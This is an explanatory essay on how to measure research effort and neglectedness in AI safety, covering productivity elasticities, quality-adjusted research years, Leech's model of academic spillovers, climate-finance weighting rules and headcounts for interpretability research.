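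This is reasonable evidence of a decline across American research as a whole, but a poor guide to AI safety. Nearly all of the estimated decline came from the expansion of universities, as graduates rose from 10% to 37% of the workforce. Graduates' choices between research and other jobs slightly raised researchers' average ability. Ability in the model also falls when researchers become a larger share of the workforce, but a field that grows from 200 to 600 people barely changes that share.

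Later entrants to AI safety could even be more able than the first ones. The field had little money or prestige at first, which may have kept many strong researchers away. An analyst could test this by adapting Ekerdt and Wu's comparison to check whether people who join or leave AI safety have better research records than those who stay.

### Whether the problem has become harder

Mistaking a fall in researchers' ability for a harder problem can change whether existing knowledge appears to help or hinder further research. If productivity grows by 1.5% a year, Ekerdt and Wu's data give a φ of −0.72 without adjusting for ability and 0.07 after adjusting for it. The first value means that each doubling of knowledge cuts a researcher's yearly additions to it by 39%, while the second means that each doubling raises them by 5%.

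How hard research seems to have become also depends on the measure of output. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a percentage improvement. A team of constant size that added the same amount to knowledge every year would therefore appear less and less productive, because each addition would be a smaller percentage of the total. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on the paper, questions the use of steady percentage growth as the benchmark. According to the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, Fort and co-authors studied more than four decades of company data, including patents, and found that companies were getting at least as many ideas per dollar of research as before.

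An analyst of AI safety faces the same choice. The number of papers could grow in proportion to the number of researchers while each new paper contributes less to a solution than the one before. The number of papers would then have an elasticity of 1, and progress could still have logarithmic returns. The analyst can avoid counting the difficulty twice by using papers to estimate the elasticity and a logarithm to describe progress, provided that papers do not themselves become harder to produce.

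### What is known about AI research

The closest figure for AI research is Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 on the speed of labour, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 0.7. With the same computing power, quadrupling every researcher's speed would make research 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. Extra people add less than extra speed, so a field that grew from 100 researchers to 400 would do at most the work of about 214 researchers at the original output per person. Across the plausible range of exponents, that upper limit runs from 152 to 264.

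These exponents are judgements about capability research. Because the exponents for labour and computing power add up to 1, doubling both doubles the pace. If an AI company's staff and computing power grew together, an analyst who looked only at staff would estimate an elasticity near 1, wrongly crediting staff with the contribution of the extra computing power.

### Differences between individual researchers

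An elasticity describes how a field's average changes, but people in the same field also differ greatly in how much they publish. In 1926 Alfred Lotka proposed that the number of authors with n papers is proportional to 1/n², a rule now called Lotka's law. For every 100 authors with one paper, there would be 25 with two and about 11 with three. About 61% of all authors would have only one. If nobody has more than 100 papers, the top fifth of authors would write about 68% of all papers and the bottom half about 16%.

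Output was less concentrated at the top in Svein Kyvik's 1989 data on Norwegian university faculty. The most productive 20% produced half of the output, and the less productive half produced about 15%.

| Group | Share of output | Output per person, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Most productive 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Middle 30% | 35% | 1.2 |
| Least productive 50% | 15% | 0.3 |

If these figures were used as quality weights, 20 people from the top group would count as 50 average researchers and 20 from the bottom group as 6. Such differences largely cancel out in a big field. If people are drawn at random from the three groups, the typical error from ignoring quality is about 3% in a field of 600 and 19% in a team of 20. Both percentages are somewhat too low because they leave out differences within each group. Quality therefore matters for a whole field mainly if the field attracts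 unusually strong or weak researchers. On a narrow problem, two or three exceptional people can affect the estimate as much as a mistake in the head count.

Publication counts are a crude measure of quality because they give the same weight to minor and major results. They leave out failed projects and unpublished company research, and usually also software, advice to colleagues and reviews of other people's drafts. The counts also reflect working conditions. A professor with few teaching duties and ten students will appear on many papers, and if the head count also includes those students, giving the professor a high weight counts the students' work twice.

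Qualifications are easier to observe than output, but predict only part of it. Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison (2026), in *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?*, found that economists with doctorates from the top eight American departments produced 60–75% more impact-adjusted publications than comparable graduates of other American departments. That is far smaller than the eightfold gap between Kyvik's top and bottom groups, so an analyst who weights people by where they studied will miss most of the variation.

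According to UAlbany's *Mapping Innovation, Output in the Publishing Life Cycle*, the quality of an individual scientist's research declines with experience, but those who remain active have higher average ability than young researchers because weaker scientists are more likely to leave. An analyst may therefore be right to give experienced researchers more weight as a group, even though experience did not improve their individual work.

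### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and trains people for the field, commissioned models that combine several such weights. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* explains the unit they use, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work by an average research scientist at the peak of their career, done now, on adversarial robustness, which means making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them. Other work counts for more or less than this:

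| Weight | What counts as 1 | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 2,000 a year | In proportion |
| Type of researcher | Research scientist | Professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Average machine learning researcher | About 0.9 to 1.5 for students in the programmes |
| Relevance | Adversarial robustness | 0 for work of little use to safety, 10 for research on trojans |
| Productivity | Career peak | About 0.5 halfway through a PhD |
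| Timing | Work done now | 20% less for each year of delay |
| Staying in AI | Certain to stay | The probability of staying |

Trojans are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in an AI model and can trigger later. The model used to estimate a programme's benefit multiplies the seven weights at each point in a person's career and adds up the results over 60 years. The benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it.

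In the simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist who starts in two years and works for 58. The programme moves their future work to adversarial robustness from topics with a relevance of 0, and the other weights stay at 1. Each student then adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, for a total of 11.6. The 20% discount for delay would reduce the 58 years to the equivalent of 2.9 and the total to about 0.6 QARYs. A modest disagreement about the value of early research can therefore change the estimate more than most errors in the number of students.

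An estimate of this year's effort can drop the weights for timing and for staying in AI, because they concern future careers. The weight for type of researcher still has a large effect. A group of two professors, three research scientists and five PhD students at mid-degree counts as 20 + 3 + 0.25, or about 23 scientist-years, 86% of it from the professors. If a professor were worth two scientists instead of ten, the total would be about 7. If the tenfold weight reflects what a professor's whole group produces, it could also count students' work twice.

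The model may discount PhD students twice for the same reason. They get a weight of 0.1 for their type and a productivity weight of about 0.5 for being early in their career, so each student counts as about a twentieth of a scientist. A commenter defending the model said that the average scientist is probably cited more than ten times as often as the average PhD student. But part of that gap exists because students have had less time to publish and learn, which the productivity weight already covers.

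### The funded scientist who counted as 84 years

For comparison, the same post estimates that paying one research scientist to work on trojans for a year produces 84 QARYs, and that funding a PhD student for five years produces 8.7. A commenter found these figures confusing and expected funding one person to produce far fewer years of research.

A reply explained that the model assumes the scientist is ten times as able as the average machine learning researcher and trojans are ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which multiply to 100. Discounting work done later in the year reduces this to about 90, and the other weights reduce it to 84. For the student, the rough calculation was 100 × 0.5 (productivity) × 0.1 (type) × 5 (years) × 0.5 (timing) = 12.5. More exact inputs reduce this to roughly the published figure.

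The reply explains where the 84 came from but does not justify the two tenfold weights. The post calls its assumptions "first-pass guesses" and says that the funder would have to select unusually productive people reliably. Under Lotka's law with a maximum of 100 papers, only about one author in 75 has ten times the average number. The post also warns, when discussing students, that differences in ability are much harder to predict than to see afterwards. Another commenter looked through the code, found that every ability setting had a value of 1, and asked where the factor of 10 came from, but nobody answered in the thread.

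The size of the unit doesn't affect a comparison between two programmes that uses the same weights for both, but the weights can determine which one comes out ahead. The scientist costs $500,000 and yields about 170 QARYs per million dollars, while the student costs $250,000 and yields 35 per million. The two yields would be equal if an hour of the student's work were worth about half as much as an hour of the scientist's, instead of a tenth as much.

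Comparing QARYs with an ordinary FTE total is misleading. Adding the scientist's 84 QARYs to 600 FTE would make one person look like 12% of the field. Before combining the figures, an analyst has to apply the same kinds of weights to all 600 people and rescale relevance so that work aimed directly at the problem counts as 1. The scientist would then count as ten if the ability estimate is right, and as one if it is not.

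### Inferring effective headcount from output

Instead of weighting each person, an analyst can work backwards from what a field produces. If the only correction needed is for duplication, the equation for new ideas gives

effective headcount now = effective headcount then × (output now ÷ output then)^(1/λ).

If output doubles and λ is 1, the effective headcount has doubled. If λ is 0.5, it must have quadrupled, because duplicated work offset half of its logarithmic growth. This headcount is expressed in researchers of the original standard, so it accounts for changes in ability without measuring anyone's ability.

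The estimate is very sensitive to λ because the exponent is divided by it. Silva counted 160 safety papers in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025, an eightfold rise. Suppose the 2023 papers took one person-year each.

| Assumed λ | Growth in effective headcount | Effective headcount in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 1,280 |
| 0.75 | 16 times | 2,600 |
| 0.5 | 64 times | 10,300 |

The last figure is hard to believe, since 1,282 papers would have taken more than 10,000 researchers of the original standard. The formula assumes that only effective labour and duplication affect the number of papers, but researchers also relabelled existing work, and AI tools made papers quicker to write. The estimate therefore counts both effects as extra researchers, and a low λ makes the error larger.

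A value of λ estimated in another field reflects the conditions of that field. Chip research took place in large companies whose equipment improved along with their staff. A figure of 0.63 from American researchers as a whole reflects the expansion of universities and measures falling ability, so using it for λ would mean treating a decline in researchers' ability as duplicated work. An estimate from an old discipline may include the effect of exhausted topics, which logarithmic returns already account for. None of these figures would suit a young field that recruits from machine learning and depends heavily on computing power.

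AI safety's own history would be a better source, but the early head counts are too uncertain. McAleese's list implies 604 technical FTE in 2025 and anywhere from 26 to 108 in 2016, depending on how fast its groups grew. If the field's output had risen sixfold between those years, the elasticity would be 1.04 with the higher starting figure, which would suggest no loss from growth, and 0.57 with the lower, which would suggest that each doubling of staff raised output by less than half.

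An analyst could compare research groups of different sizes in the same year, checking, for example, whether groups of 20 produce four times as much good work as groups of five. This avoids the need for old staff lists and removes some of the effect of changing tools. But larger groups may attract better people and have more computing power, so the comparison would have to allow for both. It would also miss duplication between groups, which is what a newcomer choosing a crowded problem most needs to know about.

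## Partial credit for work with other aims

Even a tiny relevance weight can add many researchers to an estimate when it applies to enough people. If 90,000 academics work on AI and 1% of their work helps with safety, they contribute as much as 900 full-time safety researchers, which is more than all the technical staff on McAleese's 2025 list. At 0.1%, they would contribute as much as 90. Analysts can't tell from staff lists and surveys which percentage is closer to the truth, so they have to model the overlap or adopt a rule for it.

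### Leech's model of academic research

Gavin Leech built such a model for the 2020 post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. Estimates that the field had fewer than 100 people and less than $50 million a year had helped persuade Leech that AI safety was the best problem to work on. Leech later decided these figures were too low because they left out academics who help with safety while pursuing other aims.

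Leech's argument relies on two overlaps. First, some research that makes AI systems more capable also makes present systems safer. For example, a system that breaks whenever its input is noisy is both less useful and less safe, so research on robustness serves both aims. Second, some research on present systems may help people control AGI. For the second overlap, the argument requires only that at least some of the work will carry over. The clearest case is research on transparency, which helps people see what a model has learned. Many academics study it, and it was central to 6 of 11 proposals for aligning AGI that the researcher Evan Hubinger had summarised.

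Leech combines the overlaps in one formula:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

- **C** is the share of academic AI work that is on capabilities.
- **S** is the share that is on short-term safety, meaning the safety of present systems.
- **CS** is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
- **SL** is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety, meaning the control of AGI.

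Capabilities work counts only if it falls within both overlaps, while short-term safety work has to fall within only the second. Leech applied the relevant share to an estimated 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. The model then cuts the value of their work by 80%, so an hour of it counts as much as 12 minutes of work aimed directly at AGI. Leech put values for the four shares in a linked online model, said none of them was obvious, and told readers to substitute their own.

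The following values are invented to show how the formula works. Take 90,000 academics, with C at 0.9, S at 0.02, and CS and SL both at 0.1:

90,000 × (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.1) = 90,000 × 0.011 = 990 people.

Capabilities research accounts for 810 of the equivalent of 990 dedicated researchers, even though only 1% of it counts. The 80% cut reduces the total to 198. That is an average of about four useful hours per academic in a 1,800-hour year, across all 90,000 academics.

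| Change to the example | Relevant people | After the 80% cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 198 |
| S doubled to 0.04 | 1,170 | 234 |
| CS lowered to 0.01 | 261 | 52 |
| CS raised to 0.3 | 2,610 | 522 |
| SL lowered to 0.01 | 99 | 20 |
| SL raised to 0.5 | 4,950 | 990 |

SL has the most influence because it multiplies both parts of the formula. It is also the hardest to estimate, since it depends on how developers will build AGI. If they scale up present methods, research on present models is more likely to carry over to AGI. Leech acknowledges that if short-term and long-term safety are separate problems, the relevance of academic work would be close to zero.

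An analyst could ask safety researchers to read a random sample of academic papers and mark the useful ones, but a small sample would give an imprecise estimate. If they found 2 useful papers in 200, the 95% range for the share of useful papers would be about 0.1% to 3.6%, which corresponds to roughly 110 to 3,200 people. Finding 55 in 5,000 would narrow the range to between 750 and 1,300 people. The readers could still be wrong about which papers will prove useful.

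Leech tried to keep the estimate low by leaving out companies, which published about a tenth as many AI papers as academics did, and every academic subject except computer science. Leech also counted university groups devoted to AGI safety as dedicated researchers, and gave academics no credit for supervising students or influencing policy. The worked example is less cautious, because it treats every academic as a full-time researcher. If they spent 40% of their time on research and the rest on teaching and administration, the 198 would fall to 79.

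Leech concluded that academics contributed at least as much, to within an order of magnitude, as the people working directly on AGI safety. This could be true even if only a small share of academics did relevant work. If there were 100 dedicated researchers and each relevant academic's work were discounted by 80%, it would take 500 relevant academics to match them, which is less than 0.6% of 90,000.

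The ten conferences in Silva's count accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. If the number of academics grew equally fast, the 198 would now be about 575. Dedicated technical staff probably grew faster than that, so indirect work could have grown while its share of the total shrank.

### Objections to the estimate

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thought there was about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions of academics and dedicated safety researchers. He thought it more likely that academic work deserved a larger discount, because alignment probably needs focused attention and people with other aims will rarely help with its core problems. He suggested comparing what the two groups had achieved instead of guessing a discount, and estimated that dedicated researchers had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value.

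If there were 100 dedicated researchers, Shlegeris's figure would mean that everyone else did the equivalent of 43 people's work, for a total of 143. Getting 43 from the example's 990 relevant academics would require a discount of about 96% instead of 80%. The 80% discount gives a total of 298, which is only about twice as large. With logarithmic returns, the estimated value of adding one more person would therefore also differ by a factor of about two. Even using Shlegeris's figure, ignoring indirect work would overstate that value by 43%.

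Another commenter was less certain about the discount, and thought that someone who works on a relevant topic without knowing about existential risk might do 10% less useful work or 98% less. Those discounts would reduce the 990 academics to the equivalent of 891 or about 20.

Neither Leech nor Shlegeris had much evidence about past achievements. Leech listed nine useful ideas that academics had produced over about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning (inferring what someone wants from their behaviour) and adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to fool it). But Leech thought two pieces of work by dedicated researchers in 2019 were more significant than any of the nine, and Shlegeris replied that this hardly suggested academics and dedicated researchers were equally productive. Leech answered that the nine were only the examples that came to mind. A fairer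 test would start from an agreed list of important ideas in alignment and trace who produced each one and why. Leech wanted such a list but didn't have time to make it.

The estimate also depends heavily on how much credit general tools receive. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that university researchers formalised reinforcement learning and backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Most safety experiments now depend on these tools, but producing more of them would not by itself align an AI system. One of Leech's commenters therefore expected past academic work to deserve significant credit and future work to deserve less and less, unless alignment becomes a focus of academic AI. An analyst who accepts this should give general research a higher relevance weight when estimating accumulated work than when estimating this year's effort.

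Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the overlaps exist but doubted that they make AI safety less neglected in any useful sense, because almost every field has them. Many academics study animals, and some of their findings bear on the welfare of farm animals, but it would be strange to conclude from this that animal welfare isn't neglected. Todd similarly argued that indirect work lowers AI safety's rank only if AI safety gets more of it than other problems do. He expected indirect work to matter most for problems that look very small. It would probably make AI safety look less neglected relative to climate change, but perhaps not relative to global priorities research.

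Leech accepted that equal spillovers would leave the ranking unchanged but argued that the absolute level still matters. People in the field need to know whether "a giant wave of thousands of smart people" is about to join them. A donor also needs the absolute level to decide whether one more researcher is worth the salary, rather than which problem that researcher should work on.

Todd's argument is less reassuring for comparisons between problems within AI safety, because commercial interest in them varies so much. A commenter who helped put AI into hospital radiology clinics described building extra models to detect unusual images and check that each scan showed the right body part. Every company that deploys AI has similar reasons to work on robustness, but few have as strong a reason to study how a future model might deceive its developers. Suppose each problem has 600 direct workers,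 but robustness also has the equivalent of 2,400 indirect workers and deception has 150. The totals are 3,000 and 750, so counting only direct workers would miss a fourfold difference, or 1.2 points of neglectedness.

Indirect work on one problem cannot always make up for a lack of work on another. If safe AI requires both robustness and alignment, thousands of people improving robustness don't reduce the need for alignment research, and a single total for AI safety would hide a shortage of alignment work.

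In a later review of the post, Leech wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", and expected companies to contribute more to safety than academics. Leech had never thought the estimate would change the overall priority of AI safety, because even the larger total was tiny compared with investment in capabilities.

### Counting only direct effort

80,000 Hours avoids relevance weights by counting only direct effort when it scores neglectedness. Solvability then has to measure the effect of doubling direct effort alone. When most of the useful work is indirect, doubling the number of direct workers makes less difference, so the lower solvability score offsets the higher neglectedness score.

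Suppose a problem has 600 direct workers and indirect work equivalent to another 2,400, for a total of 3,000. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic and that doubling this total would solve 10% of the problem, so k is 0.144. One more direct worker would then solve k/3,000, or 0.0048%, of the problem.

Doubling only the direct workers raises the total from 3,000 to 3,600, which solves

0.144 × ln(3,600 ÷ 3,000) = 2.6% of the problem.

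Dividing that 2.6% among the 600 extra people gives 0.0044% each, which is 9% too low. An analyst who counts 600 workers but leaves solvability at 10% gets 0.0167% each, about 3.5 times the correct figure.

| Method | Workers counted | Solved by doubling them | Solved per extra person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct marginal value | 3,000 | – | 0.0048% |
| Direct effort, solvability lowered | 600 | 2.6% | 0.0044% |
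| Direct effort, solvability not lowered | 600 | 10% | 0.0167% |
| Weighted total effort | 3,000 | 10% | 0.0033% |

The last row applies a weighted measure of all effort, an alternative that 80,000 Hours also accepts, to both neglectedness and solvability. The result is too low because it averages over a whole doubling, during which returns diminish. It differs from the result of the correct version of the direct method by only 0.24 points on the 80,000 Hours scale, which supports the claim that the two methods roughly agree.

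These results come from applying the framework's ratios literally. If the analyst first converts each solvability figure into k by dividing it by ln 2, the weighted total is exactly right. After the same conversion, the direct method overstates the value by a factor of 1.3 if it uses the lower solvability figure and by a factor of 5 if it doesn't.

So the 80,000 Hours argument works if someone can estimate the 2.6%. Calculating it requires knowing that there are 2,400 indirect workers, and the method was supposed to make that count unnecessary. An expert might still estimate it directly if asked a precise question, such as "How much more would we solve if the number of dedicated researchers doubled and nobody else changed what they do?" An expert who hears only "if the field doubled" may think of everyone whose work helps and answer 10%. Estimating solvability from past progress can lead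 to the same mistake, because progress made by all 3,000 workers is attributed to the 600 direct ones.

Counting only direct effort also becomes riskier when indirect effort changes quickly. If the indirect work in the example doubled to 4,800, the value of one more direct worker would fall from 0.0048% to 0.0027%, but the neglectedness score would stay the same because there would still be 600 direct workers. The analyst would have to notice the growth in indirect work and lower solvability from 2.6% to 1.5%.

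### Official rules for partial credit

Governments face a similar problem when they report how much of their spending helps with climate change, since much of the spending that helps also has other purposes. Aid donors use a system called the Rio markers, named after the environmental treaties agreed at Rio in 1992. Under the rules in the OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), officials give each project one of three scores:

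- **2 (principal):** the donor would not have funded the project without the climate objective.
- **1 (significant):** the project has another main purpose, but its documents state a climate objective and the donor designed or adjusted it to serve that objective.
- **0 (not targeted):** officials examined the project and found no significant climate objective.

The score depends on a project's stated purpose, not on its results or side effects. A project that prepares clinics for diseases that climate change makes more common can score, but a project that treats the same diseases without reference to climate change cannot. For AI safety, a similar rule would give partial credit to a company team that names safety as a secondary aim and none to a professor whose work happens to help. It would exclude most of the work that Leech wanted to count.

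If credit depends on a project's stated aims, anyone can check it against documents, but researchers could also be encouraged to add a sentence about safety to every grant application. The OECD guards against this by advising a score of 0 for vague declarations, for compliance with existing law, and for projects that only limit the damage they themselves would cause. An analyst could likewise give credit only to projects that include specific safety experiments.

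The markers are labels, and the OECD did not design them to measure amounts of money. But donors use them that way, as ONE's *The Climate Finance Files Methodology* points out, and OECD databases count the full value of projects that score either 1 or 2. When donors report to the United Nations, they choose their own percentages. The OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied* (2024) covers 30 donors, 20 of which mainly use fixed percentages. For a project with a score of 2, 19 of those 20 count 100% and Switzerland counts 85%. For a score of 1, most count between 30% and 50%, but Czechia, Iceland, Poland and Slovenia count 100%.

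Donors that assess projects individually often give lower figures for a score of 1. In Finland the most common weight was 10% for projects that reduce emissions and 20% for projects that help people adapt to climate change. In France the figures were 23% and 22%. The French agency that runs most of the projects estimates the percentage first and gives a score of 1 to anything from 5% to just under 50%, so its figures are low by definition. Even so, a $100 million project with a score of 1 might count as $100 million in Poland, $30 million in Canada and $10 million in Finland. Analysts who pick a round relevance weight for a whole category of AI research could easily disagree by as much.

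The European Union (EU) adapted the markers into weights of 0%, 40% and 100%, which it applies to whole categories of spending. The European Commission reported that €216 billion, or 20.1% of the EU's 2014–2020 budget, had gone to climate action. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) concluded that the €216 billion figure was at least €72 billion too high and that the true share was around 13%.

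One of the disputed items closely resembles Leech's calculation for academic AI research, since both get a large total by multiplying a very large base by two uncertain fractions. The Commission applied the 40% weight to a fifth of certain payments to farmers, which gives an overall weight of 8%. The payments came to roughly €219 billion, so this added €17.5 billion to the climate total. The European Court of Auditors judged the contribution to be negligible, so the disagreement was over whether the weight should be small or zero.

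The same kind of error could recur in the next EU budget. The German Environment Agency's *Climate and environmental targeting of the new EU budget for 2028–2034 overestimated* (2026) examines the weights the Commission has proposed for 543 categories of spending. It finds that seven categories or groups of related categories could fill 38% of the climate and environment quota in the plans studied without evidence of a matching benefit. The 38% is a scenario that relies on assumed budgets for several categories. Income support for farmers accounts for more than half of the 38%. The Commission gives that support a weight of 40%, but a more detailed study published by the Commission put the climate contribution of direct payments at around 21%. An analyst of AI safety should therefore put the most work into the relevance weights of the largest categories, such as general research on language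 models, and can use rough weights for small ones.

Other official systems divide each project among several categories. The OECD lets donors assign up to ten purpose codes to a project, with percentages that must add up to 100. *United Kingdom health research analyses and the benefits of shared data* (Carter, Sherbon and Viney, 2016) describes how British funders classify health research by disease and type of research. The published shares of the different types also add up to 100%, so the analysis counts each pound once.

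Dividing money in this way prevents double counting, but it doesn't measure usefulness very well, because two fields can both make full use of the same discovery. A method for detecting unusual inputs might help just as much with robustness as with catching misuse, and giving it 50% for each would understate its usefulness to both. Relevance weights for different problems therefore don't need to sum to 1, though adding up the totals for those problems would count some work twice.

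Health funders also have to classify research that could help with almost anything. According to Dimensions' *What is the background behind the Health Research Classification System (HRCS)?*, many basic science grants are classified as "Generic Health Relevance". In 2004–2005 this category received 25% of the money, compared with 20% for cancer. If an analyst divided that 25% among the other categories in proportion to their spending, the cancer figure would rise by a third, from £242 million to about £320 million. General AI research poses the same difficulty, and an analyst can report it separately instead of hiding the choice of how to allocate it inside a total.

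British funders' method for checking classifications would also work well for AI safety papers. Carter and colleagues report that two people independently classified every award in the first analysis, and that the 2014 analysis repeated this check on over 30% of awards. Two safety researchers could rate the same sample of papers for relevance, and the gap between their ratings would show how much the total depends on who chose the weights.

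The choice of rule makes a large difference even in a small example. The three people working on detecting deception contributed 2,670 effective hours when the company engineer had a relevance weight of 0.2. A rule based on stated aims would give the engineer a weight of 0, and the total would fall to 1,950. If the analyst instead gave all reliability engineering the EU's middle weight of 40%, the total would rise to 3,390.

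### Work that also advances capabilities

Neither the relevance weights used so far nor those in the QARY model can fall below zero. But research that makes AI safer can also make it more capable, which might bring dangerous systems sooner. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* wanted to compare the two effects, and thought that nearly all dedicated safety work helps safety more than capabilities, while most mainstream AI research is neutral or helps capabilities more. Leech conceded that an extra academic would probably advance capabilities more than alignment.

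Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Leech cites, illustrates the overlap with a house-cleaning robot. If engineers reward it only for reducing dust, it might throw away dusty valuables or rip open a cushion to reach the dust inside. Nobody would want to use the robot until someone found a better way to give it goals, and finding one is a form of alignment research. Garfinkel finds this encouraging because companies must solve some alignment problems before they can sell their products. Leech is less sure, since a method that works on weak systems may fail on stronger ones and still speed up their development.

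One way to include the harm is to subtract it:

net relevance = help with safety − harm from faster capabilities.

Help and harm need to be measured in the same unit, such as hours of dedicated safety research. If an hour of an engineer's work helps as much as 0.2 hours of safety research, but the extra capability creates dangers that would take 0.3 hours to offset, the net relevance is −0.1. The harm is even harder to estimate than the help, because it depends on whether someone else would soon have made the same advance.

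A negative net weight makes sense for judging a project, but not for measuring how crowded a problem is. Suppose 50,000 capabilities researchers join the earlier example, each with a net weight of −0.02. They would reduce the total from 3,000 to 2,000, and the formula k/E would raise the estimated value of one more safety researcher by half. This is the wrong reason to raise the estimate, because total effort is in the formula to account for the easier opportunities that earlier workers have already taken, and faster progress in capabilities does not put those opportunities back. With 150,000 such researchers, the total would be zero and k/E would be undefined.

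It is better to count the help and the harm separately. The help goes into total effort, with a weight of zero or more. The harm goes into scale, because faster progress in capabilities may increase the chance or severity of a disaster. That increase may also make the next safety researcher more valuable, but the analyst has to argue for its size.

New capabilities can also make earlier safety work obsolete. If developers switch to a different kind of AI system, a safety method designed for the old kind may stop working. The accumulated total should then fall, because the old work is less relevant. The weight given to that work can drop to zero, but there is still no reason to make it negative.

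The official climate rules do not subtract harm either, and the European Court of Auditors criticised the EU for tracking only potential benefits. Modelling studies cited by the auditors suggest that EU farms would emit 2.5% to 4.2% less greenhouse gas without direct payments to farmers, although higher emissions abroad would cancel part of the reduction. The Commission nevertheless counted some of those payments as climate spending. OECD guidance gives a score of 0, rather than a negative score, for reducing emissions from the most carbon-intensive activities, such as oil and gas extraction. The auditors recommended that the Commission identify spending that might harm the climate. An analyst of AI research could similarly make separate estimates of the work that helps with safety and the work that makes the problem worse.

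The harm does matter when deciding on a particular job or grant. A safety project with a relevance of 1 and a harm of 0.3 is worth 0.7 as much as an equally relevant project that does no harm. What the researcher would otherwise do matters too. Someone who leaves capabilities work with a net relevance of −0.1 for harmless safety work with a relevance of 1 produces a net gain of 1.1, as long as the old employer does not hire a replacement. Leech thought it prohibitively hard to reduce investment in capabilities directly, but thought a large and respected academic field of alignment could draw some researchers away from capabilities work.

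## Interpretability research counted by each method, and the effect on its priority

Interpretability is the study of how AI models work internally. A trained model consists of billions of numbers called weights, and it computes further numbers, called activations, each time it processes an input. Researchers examine both to find out how the model arrives at its answers. If they succeed, they could check whether a model is deceiving people even when its behaviour looks harmless. Interpretability is a good test of the methods for estimating research effort because several sources help estimate the field's size and many academics do similar work for reasons other than safety.

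### Fixing the boundary

A workable boundary includes research that mainly aims to explain, monitor or correct a model through its weights or activations. It excludes tests of a model's outputs alone and monitoring of its written reasoning. Academic research on explaining a diagnostic model's decisions to doctors is indirect work and gets partial credit.

The value of a solution has to match this boundary. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, an August 2025 guide to mistakes in rough estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness, recommends starting from the work that counts as effort and defining the problem as what that work could achieve. For interpretability, this is the harm that people could avoid by understanding models better. It is less than the harm from all AI disasters, because some disasters could happen even if researchers understood the models perfectly.

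The guide also shows how widening a problem can raise its score without changing what anyone does. Suppose a charity plans to vaccinate 100 people, then redefines its problem to include 100,000 more in a war zone, whom it can hardly reach. Importance rises about a thousandfold and existing effort barely changes. An analyst who assumes tractability never differs by more than a factor of 100 will score the charity at least ten times higher, though the next dollar still goes to the first 100 people. Defining interpretability as "understanding every future AI system" would inflate its score in the same way.

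### Staff of interpretability organisations

McAleese's 2025 table lists ten organisations under interpretability, with 122 FTE between them. Anthropic has 40, Goodfire 29, Transluce 15, David Bau's research group 12 and Timaeus 8. The other five have 18 in total.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives each organisation a single category, so it overcounts interpretability researchers at some organisations and undercounts them at others. It counts all 40 of Anthropic's researchers as working on interpretability, but Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a yearly survey of the field, lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic, only one of which is called interpretability. It counts none of Google DeepMind's 30, although McAleese mentioned the company's interpretability team when he explained whom he had included. If the true figures are 30 at Anthropic and 10 at Google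 DeepMind, the errors cancel and the total stays at 122. If they are 20 and 5, the total falls to 107.

The list also omits people. One commenter suspected that the true total for the whole field is 50–100% higher than the list shows. If the same is true of interpretability, its total is 183 to 244.

Six of the ten groups were founded in 2024, and they account for 57 of the 122 FTE. If each group had been its present size since its founding year, the ten would have done 406 researcher-years of work by the end of 2025, or 3.3 times the current annual effort. Cotton-Barratt's formula gave a multiple of 5.8 for technical AI safety as a whole, so interpretability looks less crowded when measured by accumulated work than by current staff. The 406 researcher-years exclude any work done before 2021, when the oldest group on the list was founded.

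### Ranges for each research agenda

Arb Research divides technical AI safety into about 70 research agendas and gives a range of full-time equivalents (FTE) for most of them. Fourteen of the agendas come under interpretability.

| Agenda | What researchers try to do | FTE | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms a model has learned | 100–200 | 33 |
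| Sparse coding | Split activations into recognisable features | 50–100 | 44 |
| Monitoring concepts | Track internal signs of, for example, refusal or planning | 50–100 | 11 |
| Activation engineering | Change behaviour by altering activations | 20–100 | 15 |
| Data attribution | Trace behaviour to examples in the training data | 30–60 | 12 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply simple tools to present safety problems | 30–60 | 3 |
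| Other interpretability | Various | 30–60 | 19 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | Find what a model knows but does not report | 20–40 | 9 |
| Lie and deception detectors | Detect when a model is lying | 10–50 | 11 |
| Learning dynamics | Study how internal structure forms during training | 10–50 | 14 |
| Representation geometry | Look for simple patterns in how models store information | 10–50 | 13 |
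| Model diffing | Compare a model before and after further training | 10–30 | 9 |
| Causal abstractions | Test whether a model follows a proposed algorithm | 10–30 | 3 |
| Human inductive biases | Compare how models and people learn | 4 | 6 |
| Sum | | 384–934 | 202 |

These ranges are informed guesses. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and says its staff are not specialists in most of the topics. Its *Methodology* page describes how the team collected over 3,000 links, sorted them with a language model and checked them by hand, but it gives no rule for setting the FTE ranges. The team asked ten friends to review the draft and 50 safety researchers to check the parts they knew best. Even so, a reader found three invented paper titles and an invented critique in the published entry on one organisation. The entry now lists the real papers.

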